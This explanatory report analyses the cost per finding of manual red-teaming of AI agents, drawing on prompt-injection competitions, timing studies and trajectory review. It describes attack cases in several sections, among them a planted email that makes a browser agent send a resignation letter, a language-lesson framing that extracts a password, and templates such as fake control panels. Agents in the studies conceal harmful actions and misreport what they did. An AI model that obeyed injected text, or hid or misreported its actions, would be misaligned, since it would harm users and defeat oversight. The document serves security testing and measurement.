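# Time and cost per finding in manual red-teaming of AI agents

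## What a manual agent test is and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, browsing the web or operating a computer. Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find harmful behaviour before other people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of researchers, defines it as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Red-teaming is manual when a person chooses and adapts each attack, even if software runs the attack or scores the result. In automated red-teaming, a program, usually another language model, chooses and adapts the attacks.

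Developers, government institutes and contractors spend people's time on manual testing and will want to know what each finding costs. For a chat model, the cost depends largely on how fast a person can type and read. For an agent, testers also have to set up working accounts and files for each test and go through a long record afterwards.

### One chat attempt and one agent trial

The *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes a three-hour contest in January 2026 in which more than 80 testers tried to extract secrets from simulated AI applications. One application's hidden instructions contained a password and an order not to reveal it. When Cambodian testers asked for hints in English, it gave three without revealing the password. When they asked in Khmer and presented the request as part of a language lesson, the reply contained the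 password. Each attempt consisted of a typed message, a reply, and a verdict anyone could reach by reading the reply, and after a failure the tester typed a different message.

For an agent, the nearest published counterpart is a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent that can click and type in the user's own accounts. To run such a test manually, a tester would set up an email account, fill it with plausible mail and add one message containing instructions meant for the agent. The tester would then act as an ordinary user, ask the agent to write an out-of-office reply and wait for it to stop. Afterward, the tester would read through the agent's actions and check the sent folder. In OpenAI's demonstration, the planted message told the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter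 of resignation. The agent sent it and never wrote the out-of-office reply. OpenAI's automated attacker found this attack, so the demonstration doesn't show how long a person would have needed, but the steps are the same whoever writes the email.

In this technique, called indirect prompt injection, the attack is hidden in material the agent reads rather than sent by the user. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agents, the attacker controls some of what the agent reads, but not the user's instruction, the model's weights or how the tools work.

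A trial is one run of the agent from a defined starting state under one attack, and it includes everything from the prepared inbox to the verdict. An "attempt" is whatever a campaign counts as one try, which may be a single message, a whole conversation or a full trial, so attempt counts from two campaigns can't be compared without knowing what was counted in each.

The environment is the set of accounts, files, websites, tools and planted data in which the agent acts. In the Singapore example, it consisted mostly of a few lines of hidden instructions. An inbox takes more work to set up and needs resetting between trials. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to automated testing whose definitions also apply well to manual work, advises starting every trial from a clean environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, the model Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking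 through the saved file history of earlier trials. Similarly, a red-teamer who leaves yesterday's planted email in the inbox can no longer tell which message the agent obeyed.

The record of a trial, called its trajectory, is the full sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. *AgentDrift* breaks each step into four parts: a thought, a choice of tool, the details passed to the tool, and the result. A fifty-step run therefore has two hundred entries to look through. Fifty steps is a realistic length, since OpenAI reports attacks that steered its agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

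Testers also need to check the outcome, which Anthropic distinguishes from the trajectory and defines as the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent announces a flight booking when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, an agent under attack may claim to have forwarded a document that never left the outbox. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which concerns automated attacks, includes both checks in its definition of a red-teaming attempt, with the judge examining the trace of the run and the final state of the environment.

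Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. If a planted email works one time in four, three trials will all fail with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. Chat applications vary too, and IMDA saw identical prompts leak data on one occasion and fail on another. But a chat tester can resend a message in seconds, whereas an agent tester has to restore the inbox and wait through another run.

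How much of the time spent waiting for the agent counts toward the cost of a test depends on what else the tester can do meanwhile. Attended time is the time a tester must give to a trial, as distinct from the time the agent takes to run. If an agent runs for fifteen minutes and the tester watches throughout, all fifteen minutes are attended, but if the tester has three other trials going, perhaps only the time spent setting up the trial and reading the output is attended.

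### The cost identity

With these terms the cost of a campaign reduces to one line of arithmetic:

Cost per finding = (E + n(t·w + c)) / F

E is the cost of the environment, n the number of trials, t the attended hours per trial, w the cost of a tester hour, c the computing cost of a trial, and F the number of distinct findings. A distinct finding is a reproducible weakness that differs in cause from those already recorded. A successful attack is any attempt that met the campaign's criterion for harmful behaviour, repeats included, so one weakness can produce fifty successful attacks and still add only one to F. (People disagree about where one finding ends and the next begins, which the next section takes up.)

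The time t includes thinking up an attack, resetting the inbox and reading the trajectory. E covers one-off work, such as building the mock company that the inbox belongs to. No variable covers sorting duplicates at the end, and a campaign that leaves this work out will look cheaper than it was.

A ratio of this form already appears in automated penetration testing, which simulates attacks on a computer network to find its weak points. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI agents attacked a deliberately vulnerable practice network. The model Opus 4.8, running inside purpose-built software, produced 31 confirmed findings for $112.40, or $3.63 each. Prompted directly, without that software, it produced 18 for $148.60, or $8.26 each, partly because it used computing on findings that turned out not to be real. For comparison, the paper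 assumes a junior human tester working 8 to 16 hours at $150 an hour. Spread over the same 31 findings, that would come to between $39 and $77 each. None of these prices carry over to manual red-teaming, in which people attack AI systems, but the practice of dividing cost by *confirmed* findings does.

The table below applies the identity to a chat campaign and an agent campaign, using invented inputs. Both campaigns have thirty hours of tester time, the same wage and ten findings, so any difference in cost per finding comes from other costs.

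| Invented example | Chat campaign | Agent campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, E | $500 | $6,000 |
| Trials, n | 600 | 75 |
| Attended time per trial, t | 0.05 hours (3 minutes) | 0.4 hours (24 minutes) |
| Tester hour, w | $60 | $60 |
| Computing per trial, c | $0.02 | $2 |
| Distinct findings, F | 10 | 10 |
| Tester time in total, n·t·w | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Computing in total, n·c | $12 | $150 |
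| Whole campaign | $2,312 | $7,950 |
| **Cost per finding** | **$231** | **$795** |

Tester time accounts for 78% of the chat campaign's cost. In the agent campaign, the environment accounts for 75% and tester time for 23%. Computing is a small share of both. Faster or cheaper testers are therefore the main way to save money on the chat campaign, but halving testers' wages on the agent campaign would save only 11%.

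That result depends heavily on n. At these prices, the environment costs more than the testers until the campaign passes 250 trials, when n·t·w reaches $6,000. The result also depends on how many campaigns share the environment. If ten do, each one's share is $600, the cost per finding drops to $255, and tester time is again the largest item. A published cost for an agent campaign therefore means little unless readers know whether the environment already existed.

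The example also shows why yield needs a unit, since the choice of unit can change which campaign looks better. Yield is the number of findings per unit of effort, with the kind of finding and the unit both stated. The two invented campaigns have the same yield per attended hour, one finding every three hours. The agent campaign's yield per trial is eight times higher, with ten findings from 75 trials against ten from 600, but its yield per dollar is about 3.4 times lower.

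A low cost per finding can be a bad sign, because findings are easier to get from a badly defended agent. The ratio rises towards infinity as F approaches zero, which can happen because the agent is well defended or because the testers are incompetent. The figure therefore applies only to a particular team testing a particular target.

### How little campaigns publish

Filling in the identity for a real campaign requires at least the hours, the pay and the findings. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published works on AI red-teaming, 38 manual and 190 automated. They started from earlier reviews, searched four paper databases and followed up related works until they found nothing new. They focused on the instructions that testers receive, but also recorded duration, number of testers and incentives where they could.

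The manual engagements ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. An appendix sorts the 38 works into lists, and a count of the entries shows that reporting is patchy. The lists give a duration for nine works: two under an hour, four lasting hours or days, and three lasting weeks. They give the number of testers for nineteen works, fifteen of which had fewer than 100. All nine works with a duration also have a headcount, so the lists allow even a rough estimate of tester hours for only about a quarter of the works.

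Only three of the twelve works listed under monetary incentives also have a duration and a headcount. Two of the three tested chatbots. In the third, cybersecurity professionals received $2,000 for ten hours of work, but they were attacking ordinary computer systems, in competition with an AI agent. No listed work therefore has pay, duration and headcount for people attacking an agent.

The lists give no duration for the paper on a large public competition against agents, though its organiser, Gray Swan (2025), states that it ran for a month, with 1.8 million attempts and $171,800 in prizes. The month is how long the contest stayed open, so it doesn't show how many hours anyone worked. The same problem applies to the two-week engagement at the top of the range in Feffer and colleagues. A thirty-minute crowdwork session is close to attended time, but two weeks on the calendar could be ten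 hours of work or a hundred. Feffer and colleagues also found that instructions for human testers typically concern non-agentic systems behind a simple chat interface, so most of the literature's evidence on t is about chat.

Elsewhere, organisers report scale in whatever units they have available. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that a competition to hijack agents had over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts, or roughly 600 attempts each, over an unstated number of hours. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), on public red-teaming exercises, reports 457 enrolled participants for one exercise. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents an automated testing framework, measures cost by the total number of dialogues. These are all sensible things to record, but converting any of them into money requires a guess at t.

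The Singapore contest comes closer than most. More than 80 people tested for three hours, for a total of at least 240 tester hours. Everyone solved at least one challenge in English and one in their regional language, and six people solved all fourteen. But the organisers had planted the secrets, so a solved challenge is a successful attack on a known weakness and does not count towards F. In a separate note on the contest, IMDA (2026) compares one success in English, which took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, with one in Khmer, which took a single technique and no measurable time. The English success took a little over a minute per technique, if the testers tried each technique only once. This single comparison suggests that the three minutes in the invented chat campaign are not absurdly short.

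Even if hours and pay were known, F would still depend on choices that cost almost nothing, such as how the instructions are written. Feffer and colleagues rewrote real red-teaming instructions in 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. At a fixed cost per attempt, that difference alone would cut the cost of a successful attack by about a third. The examples came with other features of the original instructions, so they may not explain the whole difference. Because the attacker was a model, the experiment could not measure whether human testers respond to their instructions in the same way.

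## What counts as a finding, on the evidence of two public competitions

A red-teaming campaign can count several things, and F in the cost identity counts distinct findings. Suppose a planted email makes an agent forward a confidential contract. That is one successful attack. If the email works again after the tester restores the inbox, it is also a reproducible attack. A campaign with several models and scenarios can also count broken pairs, the combinations of model and scenario in which at least one attack succeeded. The distinct finding is the underlying weakness, perhaps a tendency to obey any text laid out like a message from the operator. If one wording works with small changes in many scenarios and on several models, it is a universal technique.

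The results of two public competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, are detailed enough to calculate a cost for most of these kinds of finding. In the second competition, the prize money came to $4.63 per successful attack and $8,000 per universal technique.

### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first competition, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with funding from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a harmful goal and criteria for success, and released them in four waves. They ran the agents on 22 language models, whose names they hid from participants. In one scenario, the agent is a medical clerk that can access the records of 100 patients but is told to look up only the current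 user's, and the participant tries to obtain someone else's.

Participants attacked the agents directly or indirectly. In a direct attack, the participant chatted with the agent as its user. In an indirect attack, the organisers supplied a conversation already under way, and the participant filled in one slot in the data that a tool returned. In one example, the participant wrote the description of a puzzle hunt in a list of local events, with the goal of making a calendar assistant delete all the user's events for 2025. Participants did not have to build or reset an environment. The contest rules, in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, banned automation tools and required participants to write every submission themselves, so the results concern manual red-teaming.

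Software judged each attempt first. Depending on the scenario, a program checked the agent's tool calls, three language models voted on the transcript, or both methods were used. Participants could appeal a rejection to a stronger model and then to a person at UK AISI. There was no similar process for correcting wrong acceptances, and the paper describes a few. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent write in French, which its instructions forbade. A participant had it repeat the word "week-end" a hundred times. In another, the attack had to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin. A participant persuaded it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, so the agent believed the price was legitimate. The automated judges accepted both attacks, although neither met the criterion.

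Almost 2,000 people took part. Gray Swan's published results for each model add up to 62,137 successful attacks in 1,797,957 chats, or one in every 29. Success rates ranged from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B, and every model failed at least once in every scenario.

The rules let a participant score only once for each scenario on each model. The top five participants each finished with exactly 924 successes, which equals 44 scenarios times 21 models. That was probably the highest score available, with one of the 22 models left out (two joined late). If so, their 4,620 successful attacks broke only 924 distinct scenario-model pairs, because all five broke the same ones.

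### Why the same contest has success rates of 3.5% and 12.7%

Dividing successes by chats gives a success rate of 3.46%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an overall rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Using the wrong rate would put an estimate of cost per success off by a factor of nearly four. If a chat costs $1, a success costs about $29 at 3.46% and about $8 at 12.7%.

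The paper divides successes by "user sessions", a term it never defines. If a session groups several chats, the 12.7% success rate implies about 489,000 sessions, averaging 3.7 chats each. A participant who tried four versions of an attack in separate chats, and succeeded only with the last, would then count as one success in one session rather than one in four chats.

Averaging over scenarios could also have raised the figure. Participants had little reason to keep attacking an easy scenario after they had scored, so easy scenarios would attract few chats. These scenarios would carry little weight in a pooled rate but as much as any other in an average of scenario rates. Averaging over models can't explain the figure, because even the weakest model's rate per chat was only 6.49%.

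The second competition is weak evidence in favour of sessions. Its organisers counted every chat and, separately, the submissions that participants sent for judging. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of chats and 12.8% of submissions, almost the same two figures as in the first competition. A "session" may therefore have been something close to a submission, though the match could be a coincidence.

Zou, one of the organisers, gave a third figure for the rate in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the results. He put it at one violation in 25 chats, or 4%, but his own totals of 60,000 violations in more than 2 million chats work out to no more than one in 33, or 3%.

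The gap between direct and indirect attacks is more reliable, since both rates use the same unit. It also appears in every category of harm that had both kinds of scenario. For prohibited actions, such as a forbidden purchase, direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. The rates were 7.8% and 29.8% for breaches of confidentiality, and 4.8% and 15.9% for prohibited content. However, direct and indirect attacks were tested on different scenarios, so some of the gap may come from easier goals in the indirect ones.

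### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on the second competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The competition lasted three weeks, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who attacked 13 models with indirect prompt injections only. This is the agent-hijacking contest whose scale NIST reported in rounded figures. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents that call tools (to run a shop or a smart home, for example), 15 involved coding agents in software repositories, and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks. Four scenarios belonged to a pilot round, which the reported rates exclude.

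The attacker in these scenarios controlled a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a comment in a code file or an advertisement on a web page. Participants could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had a single turn, during which it could call several tools. Few real attackers know so much, and the organisers also asked model providers to switch off their additional filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, though an attacker with several turns might do better.

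An attempt here also involves much less work than a full trial of the kind described in the previous section, because the organisers had prepared everything before the last turn and software checked the outcome. A developer who pays people to test an agent in a live inbox shouldn't expect attempts to be as quick or as cheap.

To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and conceal it from the user. A program checked the action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment, and the reply passed if every score exceeded 7. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven checked only the action and two checked only the reply.

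The concealment requirement removed a large share of the successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases, for a reported success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, had a success rate of 0.5% and passed the second judge only 24% of the time, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Without the second judge, Gemini's success rate would have about doubled and Opus's about quadrupled. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, defends the requirement because users can't protect themselves from attacks they can't see. The requirement makes sense for measuring danger, but a developer would also want to fix an agent that leaks a file and then admits it.

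After duplicates were removed, participants had made 271,588 chats and 67,634 submissions, with 8,648 successes, or one for every 31 chats. Only one in eight submissions succeeded, even though participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Only exact copies sent by the same participant to the same model in the same scenario counted as duplicates, so an attack resent with one comma moved counted as new.

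Success rates also differed by type of agent, at 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding, or about 21, 32 and 40 attempts per success. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding agents resisted attacks better because their scenarios came from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training. In many tool-use scenarios, a language model made up the tools' output. If this explanation is right, a simulated environment lowers the cost per success partly by producing successes that wouldn't occur in a real one. The order of the three settings doesn't hold for every model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%).

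### Prize money per finding

The table shows each competition's prize pool divided by each available count. The counts of attempts, successes, strategies and universal techniques are reported figures, but the other two rows need some explanation.

| What is counted | 2025 challenge | Prize money each | Arena | Prize money each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1.8 million | $0.10 | 271,588 | $0.15 |
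| Successful attack | 62,000 | $2.77 | 8,648 | $4.63 |
| Reproducible attack (assuming half repeat) | – | – | about 4,300 | about $9 |
| Broken pair of model and scenario | 968 | $177 | about 380 | about $105 |
| Attack strategy | – | – | 27 | $1,481 |
| Universal technique | – | – | 5 | $8,000 |

In the 2025 challenge every model failed in every scenario, so the number of broken pairs is 22 times 44. The number for the Arena is an estimate. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks per pair for a benchmark. They kept 2,679 in total, an average of seven per pair, which suggests about 380 pairs. Because no pair had more than nine, there must have been at least 298. The figure for reproducible attacks is based on the assumption that half of the successes would work again, which is a rough reading of the reruns described below.

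In the Arena, the most expensive kind of finding costs about 1,700 times as much as a successful attack. Which competition looks cheaper also depends on what is counted. The 2025 challenge cost less per successful attack but more per broken pair, because its participants broke each pair about 64 times on average, compared with about 23 times in the Arena.

These figures cover only prize money and leave out the cost of the participants' labour, the platform, scenario design and model use. Labour alone could cost more than the prizes. If each chat in the Arena took one minute and a tester's hour cost $60, as in the invented example in the previous section, the labour would come to about $272,000, or $31 per successful attack.

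Prize money per success isn't a market price either, since the organisers fixed the pool in advance. Under Gray Swan's 2025 rules, one part of the prizes was a $15,000 pot shared equally among successes. Each success would be worth $5 if there were 3,000 and $2.50 if there were 6,000, so a low figure can just mean a large turnout. The same will be true of the challenge with a record $300,000 prize pool that Gray Swan announced in its *Latest News* in October 2026.

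### Repeats and failed reruns

In the Arena, successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Because the number of scenarios was fixed, more successes did not necessarily mean more new findings. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that count towards the results. Its success rate implies about 1,670 successful attacks, or 45 per scenario, so nearly all of them repeated a result somebody had already obtained. Successes against some models also rose faster at certain points. Dziemian and colleagues link the sharpest rises, for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, to the discovery of templates that worked in many scenarios, so a single discovery could add many successes.

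The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of chats, of submissions and of successes. They averaged about 4,800 chats each, compared with about 80 each for the other 414 participants. If the same 50 people led on all three measures, their attempts succeeded about as often as everyone else's, and they had more successes because they tried more often. They may also have chosen harder targets. The mean of 19 successes per participant is not typical of either group.

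Many of the successful attacks didn't work a second time. Dziemian and colleagues reran the 2,679 benchmark attacks against all the models. Even for the Claude and GPT models, up to half of the attacks failed when rerun on the model they had originally succeeded against, and some of the weaker models had similar rates. The competition had judged each attack only once, which Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

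A success rate alone doesn't show whether successful attacks will work again. Suppose participants send 100 different attacks and three succeed. Those three might work every time and the other 97 never, or all 100 might work 3% of the time. The success rate is the same in both cases, but in the first all three successes will repeat, while in the second each has only a 3% chance of repeating. The Arena's reruns suggest a mixture of reliable and lucky attacks. Some of the failures on rerun may also come from the judge, since a language model can score two similar replies differently.

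For this reason, some developers require findings to be reproducible. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a programme for outside researchers, accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the hijacking is "reproducible at least 50% of the time".

Ten reruns can be too few to check such a condition reliably. Suppose a tester reruns an attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 75% will pass 98% of the time, and one with a true rate of 25% will pass 8% of the time. But an attack that works exactly half the time, and so meets the condition, will fail the check 38% of the time. In the cost identity, these reruns raise n without adding to F, and every candidate needs them, including those that turn out to be flukes.

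### Which count suits a developer who has to fix the agent

Successful attacks are the easiest to count, and repeats among them have some value. Gray Swan gives developers the attack data on their own models so that they can train defences, and fifty variants of an attack are more useful for training than one. Successes also allow comparisons between models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by CAISI, the centre within NIST that helped to analyse the Arena, reports that the models differed sharply in how many successful attacks participants found.

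The number of successful attacks is a misleading measure of how much there is to fix, though. About 60 of 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with about 1,670 of 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a success against Opus took 17 times as many attempts. But the successes against Opus covered 13 scenarios and those against Gemini covered 37. That is about 920 attempts per broken scenario for Opus and 530 for Gemini, a ratio of less than two. This ratio understates the difference between the models, because once attacks on Gemini had succeeded in all 37 scenarios, further attempts couldn't add any more. Even so, someone planning repairs would learn more from the number of broken scenarios than from the number of successful attacks.

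Judging errors also have little effect on the number of broken pairs. To build a benchmark from the 2025 challenge, the organisers applied a stricter judge and then kept up to five attacks per pair. This left 4,700 attacks, so at least 940 of the 968 pairs still had a valid one. Even if the original, more lenient judging had let through thousands of false successes, removing them would hardly have changed the number of broken pairs.

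This count is weak because the organisers set its maximum. If they had written 88 scenarios, the challenge might have produced twice as many "findings" about the same agents. When every pair is broken, as in 2025, the count also stops distinguishing between models. One cause can also break many pairs. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a single template that worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash, in 50% and 45% on two other Gemini models, and in 33% on each of two further models. That is about 96 broken pairs, a tenth of the total, from one text with only the request changed. A developer with a single product should count broken scenarios instead of pairs. Another option is to count beaten defences, which a developer can change directly. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) describes a contest in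 which participants wrote indirect attacks against specific defences.

Reproducibility matters most when the developer has to check that a fix worked. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row would happen by chance only 3% of the time even if the fix did nothing, so five failed reruns are reasonably convincing. An attack that used to work one time in four needs 11 failures for similar confidence, and one that worked one time in ten needs 29. A threshold of 50% therefore keeps the number of reruns needed low, but it excludes attacks that could do real harm. An email that hijacks an agent one time in ten will hijack about a hundred agents if sent to a thousand. It seems better to record how often each attack succeeds on reruns than to discard every finding below a threshold.

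Developers would most want to hear about universal techniques, since one fix might stop many attacks. The largest group in the Arena presented the agent with a fake control panel for a simulated world, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that beat robust models also tended to work on other models, so a tester who breaks the most robust one has probably found something that other developers need to fix too. The 44 benchmark attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

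However, the number of universal techniques is a very unstable denominator. Dziemian and colleagues obtained their five by grouping attacks with similar wording and keeping the groups that covered at least three scenarios. The chart of universal attacks in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* uses stricter limits of five scenarios and a higher average similarity. Only two of the Arena's five groups would meet those limits, which would raise the cost per technique from $8,000 to $20,000 with no change in what anyone had found. An agent with no universal weakness can also still have a dozen narrow ones that need repair.

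Distinct findings, the F of the cost identity, are counted by cause, which suits the developer's task best because a repair is aimed at a cause. Neither competition counted them. The 2025 rules required "meaningfully distinct" examples for one prize, which covered harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. The Arena's 27 attack strategies are the closest available count. Dziemian and colleagues had a language model label the submissions, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions, then grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters and merged the clusters down to 27. The prize money comes to $40 per strategy with 1,000 clusters and $1,481 with 27, so the price per strategy depends heavily on when the merging stopped. The average attempt also combined four strategies, and the strategies describe what the attacker wrote, such as a forged error message or a claim of urgency, rather than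 why the agent obeyed.

In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace two failures to the same line of code. Language models have no such clear equivalent, so the practical test of whether two attacks share a cause is whether one repair stops both. The developer can run that test only after making the repair, and even then retraining may have stopped the two attacks for different reasons. A campaign's F is therefore provisional when testing ends. At that point, the most useful report from a red team is probably a list of suspected causes, with the broken scenarios and rerun rate for each, so that the developer can merge or split entries as repairs succeed or fail.

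## How long one human-driven agent trial takes

The campaigns described so far have no published timings for the separate stages of an agent trial, so the durations in this section come from related work, mostly speed benchmarks, usage logs and studies in which people checked what an agent had done. The table lists what is known about each stage.

| Stage | Does it need the tester's attention? | Published timing |
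|---|---|---|
| Restore the starting state | Only if there is no saved copy | None |
| Design and plant the attack | Yes | None for agents |
| Let the agent run | Only if the tester talks to the agent during the run | Yes, for ordinary tasks |
| Read the trajectory | Yes, unless software makes a first pass | Yes, for ordinary tasks |
| Check the real state of the environment | Yes, unless a script does it | None for people |
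| Judge the outcome | Yes, at least in doubtful cases | Only together with reading |
| Write up the finding | Yes | None |

Restoring the starting state can take almost none of the tester's time if software does it from a snapshot. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes how OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of desktop tasks, stores each starting point as a virtual machine snapshot that includes open applications, files and window layout. Without a snapshot, the tester has to undo the agent's changes by hand.

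The closest timing for designing an attack comes from the Singapore contest, at just over a minute per technique, but that figure is for chat. A planted email probably takes longer to write because it also has to look like an ordinary email.

Checking the real environment matters because an agent's log can be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of people supervising agents, the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action carried out. One listed action was "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who read and believed that the agent had added three items to a food order when it had added only two. A script can do some of this checking. OSWorld pairs each snapshot with a script that inspects the final state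 of the machine. For data leaks, *Securing the AI Agent* describes planted tokens, which are unique strings that reveal a leak if they appear in the wrong place.

### How long the agent runs

Computer-use agents were slow in 2025. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two leading open-source agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. Double-spacing two paragraphs took an agent 12 minutes, compared with under 30 seconds for a person with basic computer skills. Setting up a restricted user account took one agent 50 steps and more than 40 minutes, and took the other almost twice as long. Calls to large language models took up most of this time. Each call included the history of all previous steps, so late steps could take three times as long as early ones.

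Current agents are much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 90 seconds per OSWorld task for GPT-6 Astra on a low reasoning setting. Kimi K3, on its highest setting, took 444 seconds for nearly the same score. These times run from when the agent receives its instruction to when it stops, so they exclude set-up and checking.

Longer tasks still take agents many minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains tasks that would take a skilled person from under 30 minutes to over two hours. On a selection of these, Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 914 seconds (15 minutes) on a high setting and 1,237 seconds (21 minutes) on a higher one. No other model they tested was both as fast and as high-scoring. A red-teamer can't switch to a faster model, because the model is part of what they are testing.

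Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in everyday use of Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so one trial may contain several. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A test of a typical coding request would therefore involve little waiting, but a test of whether an agent can be manipulated late in a long job could take most of an hour.

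None of these measurements involved an attack. An agent that notices an attack may stop early, and a hijacked one may carry out the attacker's task as well as the user's. No one has published a measurement of how much attacks change run times.

### How long people take to read a trajectory

Reading every transcript in full is rarely practical. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 transcripts from cybersecurity tests, many of them as long as a novel. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, failed runs averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 240 words a minute, an average failed run takes about 3.4 hours to read. The researchers had a model mark suspicious passages before the human annotators started.

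People who supervise agents at work also read selectively. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which seventeen developers said they spot-check rather than review everything.

Reading times depend on what the reader is trying to find out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve employees of a large technology company to decide whether an agent had answered a question correctly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three experienced data scientists checked errors that a language model had already flagged. For *TRAIL* (2025), annotators went through each step and labelled the errors themselves. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gives a contractor's own figures for reviewing long desktop tasks carried out by people rather than agents.

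| Study | Reader's task | Time per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Decide whether the answer is right | About 4 minutes |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Check flagged errors | 20 minutes (customer service), 30 minutes (data-science code) |
| *TRAIL* | Find and label every error | 30 minutes (general questions), 40 minutes (software repairs) |
| *AgentHorizon* | First review of a long desktop task | 102 minutes |

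The four-minute figure comes from a study with a soft limit of five minutes per task. In an earlier study by the same researchers, participants thought aloud with no such limit and took 6.5 to almost 9 minutes on average, depending on the display.

Quick checks also miss many errors. Based on the published averages, participants in the four-minute study appear to have caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. They caught the same number with a redesigned display, but felt more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

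A red-teamer has an advantage over these participants, who didn't know what kind of mistake to look for. A red-teamer who planted an instruction to forward a contract can go straight to the agent's outgoing mail, and four minutes may be enough for that. If they also want to notice harm that nobody planned, the work is closer to *TRAIL*'s, and half an hour is more realistic.

Some higher figures include several rounds of checking. Pisupati and colleagues cite *TRAIL* for a figure of about two hours to annotate one software-repair trajectory. The first pass took 40 minutes of that, and four rounds of verification took the other 80. The 102 minutes in *AgentHorizon* covers only the first review, and a second review took another 72 minutes. Its 850 trajectories came with 166 hours of screen recordings, or about 12 minutes each, so the first review took almost nine times as long as the recording.

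Better software for viewing trajectories saves a little time. In a study of eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) reports savings of 59 and 74 seconds per question for two types of question about what an agent had done. This matters much more to someone looking up one fact than to someone reading for half an hour.

Writing up a finding involves identifying its cause, which readers often disagree about. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students looked for the step where each failed run first went wrong. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement should be better for attacks than for these ordinary failures, because a planted email gives the reader an obvious place to start, but a campaign that counts findings by cause may still need a second reader. The closest timing for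 this stage is the 15 minutes per task that *AgentHorizon*'s contractor spent reviewing how mistakes had been categorised, which doesn't include writing instructions for reproducing an attack.

### When a tester can leave the agent running

Eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other work while the agent ran. A red-teamer could prepare or read other trials during that time.

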